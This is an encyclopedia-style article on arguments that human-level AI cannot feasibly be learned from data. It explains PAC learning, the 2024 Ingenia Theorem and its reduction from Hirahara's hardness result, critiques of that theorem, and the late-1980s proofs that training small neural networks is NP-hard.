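# Arguments that human-level AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

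## What it means for learning to be intractable

Most present-day artificial intelligence comes from machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large body of examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. Some cognitive scientists and theorists hold that no such procedure can feasibly produce a system with human abilities, because it would need more computation than any computer could perform. The best-known statement of this view is the Ingenia Theorem, which Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024. It states that using samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves like people is intractable. The view also draws on older results about the difficulty of training neural networks and about functions that no feasible procedure can learn if modern cryptography is secure. Critics accept much of the mathematics but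 dispute whether it describes the learning problems that people and machines face.

The theorem concerns human-like behaviour, while much of the public argument concerns human-level performance. A system can match or exceed human performance without behaving like a human. For example, a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and does not make the mistakes people make.

In the technical sense, a problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size n of the input, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to run the second algorithm.

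### Learning from samples

In learning theory, an example is an input paired with its correct output, such as a photograph and the word "cat", or a question and the answer a person gave. The distribution specifies how likely each example is to occur. Among photographs on the internet, for instance, cats are more common than aardvarks. A sample is one example drawn at random from the distribution. The learner uses samples to produce a rule that assigns outputs to new inputs, as a spam filter uses messages that users have marked to sort new mail.

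Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of successful learning in 1984. A class of rules is learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find an approximately correct rule, whichever rule in the class is the true one and whatever the distribution of the data. Theorists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The definition uses two small numbers. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of fresh samples that the learner's rule may get wrong, and δ (delta) is the largest allowed chance that the algorithm fails because its samples were unrepresentative. A method that has a 99% chance of producing a spam filter with at most 5% errors meets the standard for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

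The definition allows small errors and occasional failures from bad luck, but the algorithm must succeed on every distribution, including ones an adversary might devise. Much of the later dispute stems from this requirement.

### Representation, data and time

A claim that machines cannot learn some skill may mean that the model cannot represent a good rule, that it would need too many samples to settle on one, or that a computer would take too long to find one.

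Some models cannot represent the mechanism that a task requires. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, gives the example of an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model cannot add two integers of arbitrary length, however much text it has seen. Large neural networks are much less limited. "Universal approximation" theorems suggest that a big enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, and Guerzhoy concludes that the open question is usually whether training would find the representation.

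The number of samples needed, or sample complexity, has a simple standard bound. Suppose a mushroom has 20 yes/no features, such as white gills, a ring on the stem and growth on wood. Suppose also that the true rule for "poisonous" is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as white gills, a ring and no growth on wood. Each feature is required, forbidden or irrelevant, so the class H of possible rules has 3²⁰ members, about 3.5 billion.

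Now take a bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of samples. The chance that it agrees with one random sample is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with m independent samples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, |H| being the size of the class. The chance that even one of them survives all m samples is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives

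m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of 5% and a failure chance of 1%, the formula gives (ln 3²⁰ + ln 100) / 0.05, which is just under 532, so 532 mushrooms are enough. With 99% probability, any conjunction that fits all of them has an error of at most 5%, even though there are over a million possible combinations of features and the learner has seen at most about one in 2,000 of them.

The formula guarantees that a rule which fits the samples is a good one, but it doesn't provide a method for finding such a rule or account for computing time. For conjunctions, a learner can find a rule quickly by starting with all 40 possible conditions (one requiring and one forbidding each feature), going through the poisonous mushrooms, and striking out every condition that any of them violates. This takes at most 532 × 40, or 21,280, checks.

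Other classes are too large to search by brute force. Let H be all computer programs exactly 1,000 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so ln|H| is about 693, and the same formula gives a small data set of roughly 14,000 samples. But trying the programs one after another would take up to 10³⁰¹ trials. Whether a faster method exists is a question about computation alone, and more data of the same kind does not answer it. Some tasks have a statistical-computational gap, where the data suffice to determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. In other cases, the difficulty disappears when the learner is allowed to output a rule of a larger or different form.

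### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

To show that no shortcut exists, theorists compare learning with problems they already believe to be hard. P is the class of yes/no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, such as whether a road map contains a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which is hard to fill in but easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a method significantly faster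 than trying every group of 300.

BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using coin flips, with at most a small chance of error on any input. For instance, an algorithm can test whether two long algebraic expressions are equal by putting random numbers into both and comparing the results. Learners work from random samples and often make random choices of their own, so a proof that learning is intractable tends to assume that NP is not contained in BPP, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

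A reduction is a procedure that would turn a fast solver for one problem into a fast solver for another. For example, a programmer can rewrite the puzzle of colouring a map with three colours, so that no neighbours match, as a logical formula. The formula has three true-or-false variables for each country (red, green, blue) and clauses that forbid the same colour on both sides of a border. A fast method for satisfying formulas would then colour maps too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Three-colouring is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also find the Facebook clique.

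Hardness proofs for learning also start from a known hard problem. The prover shows how to convert any instance of that problem into a set of training examples, so that a successful learner would reveal the solution. If the original problem has no fast algorithm, then neither does the learning problem.

### Hard on some inputs, or on most

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or artificial. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which requires the problem to stay hard on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The difficulty of factoring, for example, depends heavily on the distribution. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a randomly chosen large number is often trivial. But if the number is the product of two large random primes, the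 task is hard enough that widely used encryption depends on it.

Computational Complexity points out that P and NP could differ while neural networks, and programs for satisfying logical formulas, "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". A theorem that a class is not PAC-learnable is also about the worst case. It means that each fast learner fails on some rule and some distribution of data, but leaves open whether the failure happens on photographs, English sentences or human conversation. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the 2024 theorem on these grounds, arguing that its proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed.

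### Assumptions that nobody has proved

Nearly all hardness results in this field are conditional on premises that theorists cannot yet prove, such as that P and NP differ or that a particular cryptographic function is secure. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists three proven barriers, each of which rules out a family of techniques for proving that P and NP differ. The best lower bounds on the size of general logic circuits computing an explicit function are still only a little above three gates per input, but proving that P and NP differ this way would require a bound that grows faster than any polynomial.

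P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, after an autumn in which AI systems settled many related questions. One of those results, the refutation of the strong exponential-time hypothesis, shows that conditional proofs can rest on false assumptions. In a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow named several strong assumptions the field relied on, including this hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, and thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture and, weeks later, the refutation of the hypothesis.

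The refutation also disproved the plain exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that satisfying a formula with n variables, in the standard form with three variables per clause, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, and, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and some other members of NP. Results that theorists had derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true. The algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the paper's two versions amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far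 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tractability describes how running time grows as inputs get larger, so it can mislead in either direction about how hard a problem is at a particular size.

The usual arguments against learning assume that P and NP differ, or that NP lies outside BPP, and do not need the exponential-time hypothesis. Most computer scientists still believe both assumptions. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that after the refutation he lowered from 97% to 95% his confidence that P and NP differ. He raised it to 96% in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. A day later, Basu and Sabin report, he wrote that a proof for P and NP themselves was "not far". Fortnow is equally sure that the classes differ but does not expect to see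 a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

Cryptographic premises are more vulnerable to being proved false, because they require a specific function to be hard on average. As of 28 November, no AI system had publicly broken a widely used modern encryption algorithm, according to Basu and Sabin.

Guerzhoy raises a different doubt about the premise. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that speak. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he finds it easier to believe that P = NP. This argument has force against the claim that the specific task accomplished by evolution is intractable, but much less against a worst-case theorem, which can be true even if that task was an easy case.

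### Other doubts about language models

Intractable learning is one of several reasons people have given for thinking that language models must fall short. Guerzhoy sorts these reasons into five kinds. The first is that human-level language may be uncomputable, as Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The second is that it may be computable but intractable to produce. Guerzhoy places Jerry Fodor here, who thought that a mind has to work out which of its beliefs each new event leaves untouched. The third is that human-level language may be possible to produce but not to learn from a feasible amount of data. This group includes the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues and Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. The fourth is that it may be beyond what such models can represent, which is how Guerzhoy classifies the "stochastic parrots" argument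 of Emily Bender and colleagues. The fifth is that it may not be a computation at all, which would make the whole project a category error. He places Bender and Alexander Koller's thesis that text alone cannot teach meaning in this group.

By Guerzhoy's analysis, surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning. However, he labels that group only by the amount of data, while the 2024 theorem is about computing time. The two requirements can differ enormously, as in the example of the 1,000-bit programs, where learning takes 14,000 samples but 10³⁰¹ trials.

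Most claims in the group are informal, and experiments can overturn them. Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals", but Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, did so correctly. Van Rooij and colleagues stated their claim as a mathematical problem and offered a proof, so a critic can check each step and ask whether the problem they defined is the one AI developers have to solve.

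## The 2024 proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from samples

The Ingenia Theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) invented the character in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to examine a claim they attribute to AI companies, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close and inevitable if machine learning stays on its present course. By AGI they mean a system with the generality of human thought. For example, a person can play chess, reason about why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel.

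Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real developer. The authors reason that the real task is therefore at least as hard as the idealised one, so if the idealised task is infeasible, the real one is too.

### The learning problem

Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. Both are strings of bits. The length of s is n, which measures how complicated situations can be. B is the set of all behaviours that the format allows, and Bₛ is the subset that humans might display in s.

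Suppose, for example, that each situation is a typed question and that there are 1,024 possible replies, so ten bits can encode each reply. If people might give any of 64 replies to a certain question, then Bₛ has 64 members. A machine that picks replies at random will give an acceptable one with probability |Bₛ|/|B| = 64/1,024, or 6.25%.

Dr. Ingenia has to use the samples to produce a program for an algorithm A that takes a situation and returns a behaviour. The program can be at most K long, where K represents the available memory. Dr. Ingenia can raise K by buying more memory, but there is always some limit. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

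*Given:* an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program of length at most K, for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the randomness in the sampling, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

for a situation s drawn from D.

Unlike in PAC learning, ε here is the margin by which A must beat chance, and δ is the probability that training succeeds. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the machine in the example has to give an acceptable reply 7.25% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and training has to produce such a machine in only one attempt out of 20. By comparison, the spam filter in the previous section had to be right on 95% of messages, and its training had to succeed 99% of the time.

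Both quantities may shrink as situations get longer, as long as they stay "non-negligible". A function f is non-negligible if there is a constant d such that f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ for all sufficiently large n. A margin over random choice of 1/n², which is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits, would be enough, but a margin of 1/2ⁿ would not.

### The conditions in the engineer's favour

Van Rooij and colleagues list five idealisations, all of which make the task easier than it is in reality:

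- Dr. Ingenia can sample at random and without bias.
- The data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant material.
- Dr. Ingenia may use any method to produce the AI, including machine learning methods that nobody has invented yet and methods that are not machine learning at all.
- The method only has to succeed with a probability slightly above chance, and the resulting AI only has to match human behaviour slightly better than chance.
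- An algorithm that meets this standard is certain to exist.

Real developers mostly train on material from the internet, without knowing exactly which situation prompted each piece of behaviour or who produced it. They also have no settled way of dividing a stream of behaviour into units.

The guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists comes from computationalism, the thesis that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. If computational processes in people's heads generate the data, then at least one algorithm reproduces human behaviour, the one that people run. Many other algorithms may also behave in a sufficiently human-like way. The proof assumes all this, so it differs from Penrose's claim that human thought is not computable.

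Dr. Ingenia can also assume that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in finding the program rather than in running it, and the theorem holds even if everything the human mind computes is tractable.

The programming language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks (in which signals pass only from input to output), logic circuits or finite-state machines. This excludes languages that are clearly too weak to capture human cognition. The authors think a stronger requirement would be justified, since a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, but they don't need it for the proof.

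### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as "somewhat unnatural" and without any special connection to human cognition. They use it because theorists already know that it is hard. The input is an integer k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The input comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

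- *Perfect:* some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x with probability 1.
- *Chance:* every program of size at most k predicts y with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. The extra term in the chance case is tiny. For γ = 1/2 and 1,000-bit strings, it is about one in 3 billion, so the best short program does practically no better than a coin flip.

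The cases are so far apart that, statistically, a modest number of samples is enough to tell which one holds, since the sample bound for finite classes of rules applies here as well. The difficulty is computational, as it was with the 1,000-bit programs of the previous section, because an algorithm has to find the short program, or some other sign that it exists, among about 2ᵏ candidates.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that no shortcut exists unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. (MCSP, the minimum circuit size problem, is a related question about logic circuits.) The theorist Ker-I Ko asked in 1990 whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Ko also proved that no argument could settle the question if it remains valid when every algorithm in it has access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers some fixed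 type of question in one step. Most proofs in complexity theory have this property, so Hirahara had to find one that does not.

### Where the hardness comes from

Hirahara's construction starts with an NP-hard problem that can be illustrated with a bank vault. A formula made of ANDs and ORs specifies which groups of employees can open the vault together, for example "Ann and Bob, or Bob and Carol and Dev". The problem is to decide whether some group of at most θ employees can open it. In this example, the smallest group has two members. For long formulas with many employees, even roughly approximating the size of the smallest group is NP-hard.

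Hirahara converts the formula into a source of samples. Each employee gets a long random key. To make one sample, the procedure picks a secret bit at random and splits it into shares, one for each employee. Any group that can open the vault can reconstruct the bit from its members' shares, but no other group can learn anything about the bit from its shares. The procedure then encrypts each share with that employee's key. The encrypted shares form the input x, and the secret bit is the correct output y.

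If Ann and Bob can open the vault, a program that contains their two keys can decrypt their shares and predict the secret bit every time. With keys of 10,000 bits, the program needs little more than 20,000 bits. But if every group able to open the vault has far more than two members, a program of about 20,000 bits is too short to hold the keys of any such group. The shares it can decrypt reveal nothing about the secret, and it can't distinguish the other shares from random noise, so its predictions are no better than coin flips. A fast method for telling whether some short program predicts perfectly or none does better than chance would therefore also determine whether a small group can open the vault.

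The theorem is somewhat stronger than the proof about AI requires. In the chance case, programs fail even if they are moderately longer than k and have unlimited time. In the perfect case, the short program computes only whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. The limit on size is essential because, as Hirahara notes, standard algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the samples if the rule may be long.

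The reduction uses coin flips because the keys are random, so the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. The Ingenia Theorem therefore depends on it too.

### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They assume that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, then show how to use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which Hirahara's theorem rules out.

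Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and present it to M as if it were a problem about human behaviour. The strings x play the part of situations, the bits y play the part of behaviours, and the memory limit K is equal to k. There are only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, and one of them is right in each situation, so chance level is 1/2. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run M on samples from the instance to get an algorithm A.
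2. Test A on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps a number of times and keep the algorithm with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above 1/2, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a program that meets the standard exists, so M must output one with probability at least δ on each run. In the chance case, no program of size at most k does noticeably better than a coin flip, and M can't output a longer one, so every program it outputs will do badly on a large enough test.

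This also explains why the theorem covers such a weak form of learning. M doesn't need to find the perfect program, because one that is right 51% of the time is enough evidence against the chance case, in which no such program exists.

The number of runs and tests needed depends on ε and δ. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, as before, each run in the perfect case has at least a 5% chance of producing an algorithm that is right at least 51% of the time. The chance that all r runs fail is at most 0.95ʳ, which falls below 1% at r = 90.

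The tests have to separate an accuracy of 51% from one of 50%, so the natural dividing line is 50.5%, and each measured score should be within 0.005 of the algorithm's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples. If a test uses m independent samples, the chance that the score is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Any of the 90 tests might go wrong, so the chance that at least one does is at most 90 times as large. (Adding up the separate risks in this way is called a union bound.) Setting t = 0.005 and requiring the total to be no more than 1% gives

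m = ln(90 × 2 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 196,000

The whole procedure then needs 90 training runs and about 17.6 million test samples, and it gives the wrong answer at most 2% of the time.

Smaller tests would be misleading because the procedure keeps the best of 90 scores. If 90 algorithms guessed on tests of 1,000 samples each, the best score would typically be about 54%, and the procedure would output "perfect" in the chance case.

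For other values, the number of runs r is roughly 4.6/δ, and each run needs 2 ln(200r)/ε² test samples. If δ and ε are both 1/n, situations of 1,000 bits require about 4,600 runs with 27 million test samples each. These numbers grow only a little faster than n and n², so the procedure still takes polynomial time. With a margin of 1/2ⁿ, the number of test samples would grow as 4ⁿ and the proof would fail, which is why the definition of AI-by-Learning requires non-negligible margins.

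A polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning would thus yield a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The Ingenia Theorem is that no such method exists if NP is not contained in BPP. The argument depends on M working for whatever samples the instance provides, including encrypted shares of a secret that no human ever produced. Guerzhoy objects to this requirement, quoting the paper's appendix as saying that M must learn "regardless of the distribution".

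### What the authors infer about AI

The theorem concerns a mathematical problem. To apply it to actual AI, van Rooij and colleagues treat the task of real developers as a messier and therefore harder version of Dr. Ingenia's. They accept that the task may be solvable for very simple situations, but argue that the time and number of samples required become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. The theorem by itself rules out only polynomial growth and does not specify the resources required at any particular n.

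Their conclusion about inevitability follows from treating AI development as a search through possible systems. They argue that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice must have a procedure that provably finds a human-like system in a realistic amount of time. The theorem excludes such a procedure, so the claim of inevitability contradicts it. The argument rules out only a guarantee of success. A developer could still find a human-like system by luck, though they consider this too improbable to matter. They write that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind.

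By the same reasoning, they call existing AI systems "decoys". Developers obtained these systems in a feasible amount of time, either because the training procedure was tractable or because they stopped it early, but no feasible procedure solves AI-by-Learning. The authors conclude that existing systems deviate substantially from human behaviour, that the errors "cannot be contained to be small", and that the systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. In the earlier example, that standard was 7.25% acceptable replies, where random choice gives 6.25%. Taken literally, the claim is that present systems are not appreciably better than random choice across the full range of situations people deal with.

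This conclusion needs the further premise that human behaviour is among the distributions on which tractable methods fail.

Van Rooij and colleagues know that the conclusion conflicts with most people's experience of AI. They answer that impressions of human-likeness come from easy tests, and that developers tend to present an improvement on the previous best score as if it were accuracy. In their view, a person who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite studies in which closer testing dispelled an early impression of human ability, and predict that this pattern will continue.

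They are particularly concerned about psychology, where some researchers have proposed using AI systems as models of human cognition or in place of human participants in experiments. If the systems are decoys, such research gives a false picture of the mind.

### Building a mind in parts

The authors argue that developers cannot get around the theorem by dealing with human abilities one at a time, with one model for vision, another for language and a third for planning. Their proof is again by contradiction. Suppose that it is tractable both to model every part approximately and to combine the parts into a model of the whole. The two stages together would then be a tractable way to model all of cognition, because the sum of two polynomials, such as n² + n³, is itself a polynomial. The theorem rules this out, so if the parts are tractable to make, they must be intractable to combine.

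This argument does not show that any particular part is hard to learn, but the authors claim more directly that language, reasoning, problem-solving and perception are each as general as cognition as a whole, because people can apply each of them to an unlimited range of situations. A conversation, for instance, can be about anything. The theorem would then apply to each capacity separately, and a machine that really had human-like language would be as infeasible as one with a complete human mind.

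Chess differs from human-like behaviour in that the board is fixed, the pieces are few and the rules are exact. The paper describes chess as a domain-specific task and does not dispute that AI systems can play it.

### Computationalism without "makeism"

Van Rooij and colleagues reject the project of building a mind, but not the idea that the mind computes. They argue that the field has confused what is possible in principle with what people can do in practice, and they quote Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle".

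The authors coin the word "makeism" for the view that building cognition is sufficient for explaining it. Some makeists also think that building it is necessary. Either position makes sense as a research strategy only if cognition can be built, and the authors take the Ingenia Theorem to show that building it is not feasible.

They trace the view to the early decades of AI. In 1957, Herbert Simon announced that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Twenty years later, Wendy Lehnert recommended writing programs that answer simple questions, such as "What's your name?", and studying where they break down. They agree with Lehnert that a model's failures are informative, but disagree with her suggestion that such a program could simulate the interesting parts of cognition.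 They think many early researchers gave up on AI as a way to understand the mind because the task they had set themselves was infeasible.

One of their reasons for rejecting makeism does not depend on the theorem. Many different algorithms can solve the same problem, and many different physical systems can run the same algorithm. To sort a list, for example, a computer can repeatedly swap neighbouring items that are in the wrong order (bubble sort), or insert each item in its place among those already sorted (insertion sort). Brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could carry out either method. If there are 20 possible algorithms and ten ways to implement each, 200 theories fit the same behaviour. A machine that behaved exactly like a person might therefore work in a completely different way, so its success would not explain how people think.

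The authors propose using computer science as a source of concepts and proofs for psychology. A psychologist can define a capacity such as decision-making as a mathematical problem and then ask whether the problem is tractable. If it is not, the theory needs revision, because people make decisions in a realistic amount of time. This is compatible with the Ingenia Theorem, because a mind must be able to run its own computations in a feasible time, but scientists and engineers may be unable to discover those computations in a feasible time. The authors accept that their approach is slow but argue that no faster one is available, because nobody can automate the creation or explanation of minds.

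### The restatement in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the argument two years later in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists. It warns against mistaking AI systems for theories of cognition or for minds, and recommends using AI in psychology to study the scope and limits of computational models. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, Guest compares AI models to tide tables. People could predict the tides from tables long before they knew what caused them, and she argues that a system that predicts what a person will do explains just as little.

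Van Rooij restates the 2024 result in the same release, saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". She says technology companies will not get close even if they continue to spend astronomical amounts of resources, and that at best they will produce a decoy.

This claim is stronger than that of the 2024 paper, which mostly concerned the next few decades. It also goes beyond intractability, which does not imply that a problem will remain unsolved however much anyone spends. Van Rooij also speaks here of human-level cognition, whereas the theorem concerns human-like behaviour. If a machine correctly answered a difficult question that every human would get wrong, the formal definition would count its answer as a failure, because the answer would lie outside Bₛ.

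## The proofs that training a neural network is NP-hard

The Ingenia Theorem covers any method that produces a program of limited length. An older series of proofs, which began in the late 1980s, covers the narrower task of finding the numbers that make a neural network fit a given set of examples when the network's design is chosen in advance.

A neural network consists of simple units. In the early proofs, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5 outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Hidden units pass their outputs to other units, and an output unit gives the network's answer. The architecture is the number of units and the connections between them. Training is the search for good weights and thresholds.

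The difficulty of this search mattered greatly to connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. In the 1980s they adopted backpropagation, a training method that repeatedly changes all the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error. It worked on small problems, but slowly. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989) estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grew very roughly as the cube of the number of weights, so a network ten times as large would take about a thousand times as long. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) asked whether better algorithms might exist or whether the task itself was hard.

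### Judd's loading problem

Stephen Judd had already given one answer in 1987, which he developed in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* (1988). He called the task "loading". Given an architecture and a list of examples, the problem is to decide whether the units can be set so that the network gives the right output for every example. Judd proved that loading is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network on each example.

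Judd compared loading with Valiant's account of learning. Valiant's learner knows only the grammar of the language and has to find a whole sentence. In loading, the learner is given a sentence with some words missing and has to fill them in. Judd's theorem shows that even this can be intractable.

Relaxing the requirements does not necessarily make the problem tractable. Vasant Honavar's *Book Review* (1992) of Judd's 1990 monograph lists several restricted versions that are still NP-complete. In one, the network only has to get 67% of the examples right. In another, there are no more than three examples, so the difficulty must come from the wiring of a large network. Judd also found that loading takes polynomial time for some networks with a small, fixed number of layers and a special pattern of connections.

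### Three units are enough

Judd's hard networks had irregular wiring and needed more hidden units as the number of inputs grew. Blum and Rivest proved that a much simpler network is also hard to train. It has two hidden units and one output unit, however many inputs there are. Each hidden unit receives every input, and the output unit receives the outputs of both hidden units.

Their proof is a reduction from set splitting, which is NP-complete. Suppose a school has a list of groups of friends and must divide its pupils between two classes so that no group ends up entirely in one class. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether such a division exists.

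Blum and Rivest turn each instance of this problem into training examples. The network has one input for each element of the set, and an example represents a collection of elements by setting their inputs to 1 and all others to 0. The empty collection (the origin) and each listed subset are positive examples, for which the network should output 1. Each single element is a negative example.

Take the elements 1, 2 and 3, and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}. One valid split puts 1 and 3 in one group and 2 in the other. To turn this split into a network, assign one hidden unit to each group. Each unit gives a weight of −1 to the elements of its own group and a weight of n, here 3, to the others, with a threshold of −1/2. The two hidden units, H₁ and H₂, then output 1 under these conditions:

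H₁: −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2

H₂: 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2

The output unit computes AND, so the network gives a positive answer only if both conditions hold.

| Example (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Label | Sum in H₁ | Sum in H₂ | Both above −1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | positive | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | positive | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | positive | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | negative | −1 | 3 | no |
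| (0, 1, 0) | negative | 3 | −1 | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | negative | −1 | 3 | no |

The same construction works for any valid split. Each single element has a sum of −1 in the unit for its own group, so that unit rejects it. For either unit, a listed subset has at least one member outside that unit's group, which contributes n, and at most n − 1 members inside it, which contribute −1 each. The subset's sum is therefore at least 1, so both units accept it.

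The reduction must also work in the other direction, so that any network that fits the examples gives a valid split. Suppose H₁ outputs 1 when a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ > t. It must accept the origin, where the sum is 0, so t is negative. Each element on its own is a negative example, so H₁ or H₂ must reject it. The elements that H₁ rejects form one group, and the rest form the other. If H₁ rejects element i, then aᵢ is at most t.

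Suppose a listed subset fell entirely within H₁'s group. All its weights would be at or below the negative number t, so their sum would be too, and H₁ would reject the subset. But the subset is a positive example, which the network fits by assumption. So no listed subset can fall entirely within H₁'s group, and the same argument applies to H₂.

This argument assumes that the output unit computes AND, but it could compute another function, such as OR. Blum and Rivest rule out the alternatives by adding three inputs and six examples that the network can fit only by confining its positive answers to the overlap of two regions, one for each hidden unit.

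An instance with 100 elements and 300 subsets becomes a training set of 407 examples with 103 inputs each. There are 2⁹⁹ ways to divide 100 elements into two groups, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A polynomial-time method for training this three-unit network would find a valid split without trying them all, and would do the same for every other instance. The problem remains NP-complete if every weight has to be +1 or −1, or if the network has many more hidden units, such as n², and its output unit has to compute AND.

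### A limit on connectionism, and ways round it

Blum and Rivest took their theorem as evidence that training is intrinsically difficult, and warned that using simple or regular networks would not avoid the problem. Judd concluded that learning in networks has "no efficient general solution". In *A Proposal for More Powerful Learning Algorithms* (1989), Baum wrote that the two results made it "very unlikely" that any method which only adjusts the weights of a fixed network, as backpropagation does, could learn in polynomial time.

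Hinton also called backpropagation inadequate in its current form for larger tasks, but he relied mainly on measured training times. He mentioned Judd's exponential worst case in a footnote, next to an experiment in which the number of weight updates grew only slightly faster than the number of training examples. As a remedy, he proposed building networks from loosely connected modules.

Blum and Rivest pointed out that a training problem that is hard for one network may be easy for another that encodes the input differently. In their example, the output unit computes XOR, so the answer is positive when exactly one hidden unit outputs 1. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But suppose the hidden units test whether a·x > s and b·x > t, where a·x and b·x are weighted sums of the inputs. Except at points on a boundary, exactly one of these holds when the product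 (a·x − s)(b·x − t) is negative. Expanding this product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of two inputs.

A single threshold unit can therefore replace all three if it also receives the products of pairs of inputs. With 100 original inputs, this adds about 5,000 more. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then find the unit's weights in polynomial time. The new unit has many more weights than the original network but is much easier to train.

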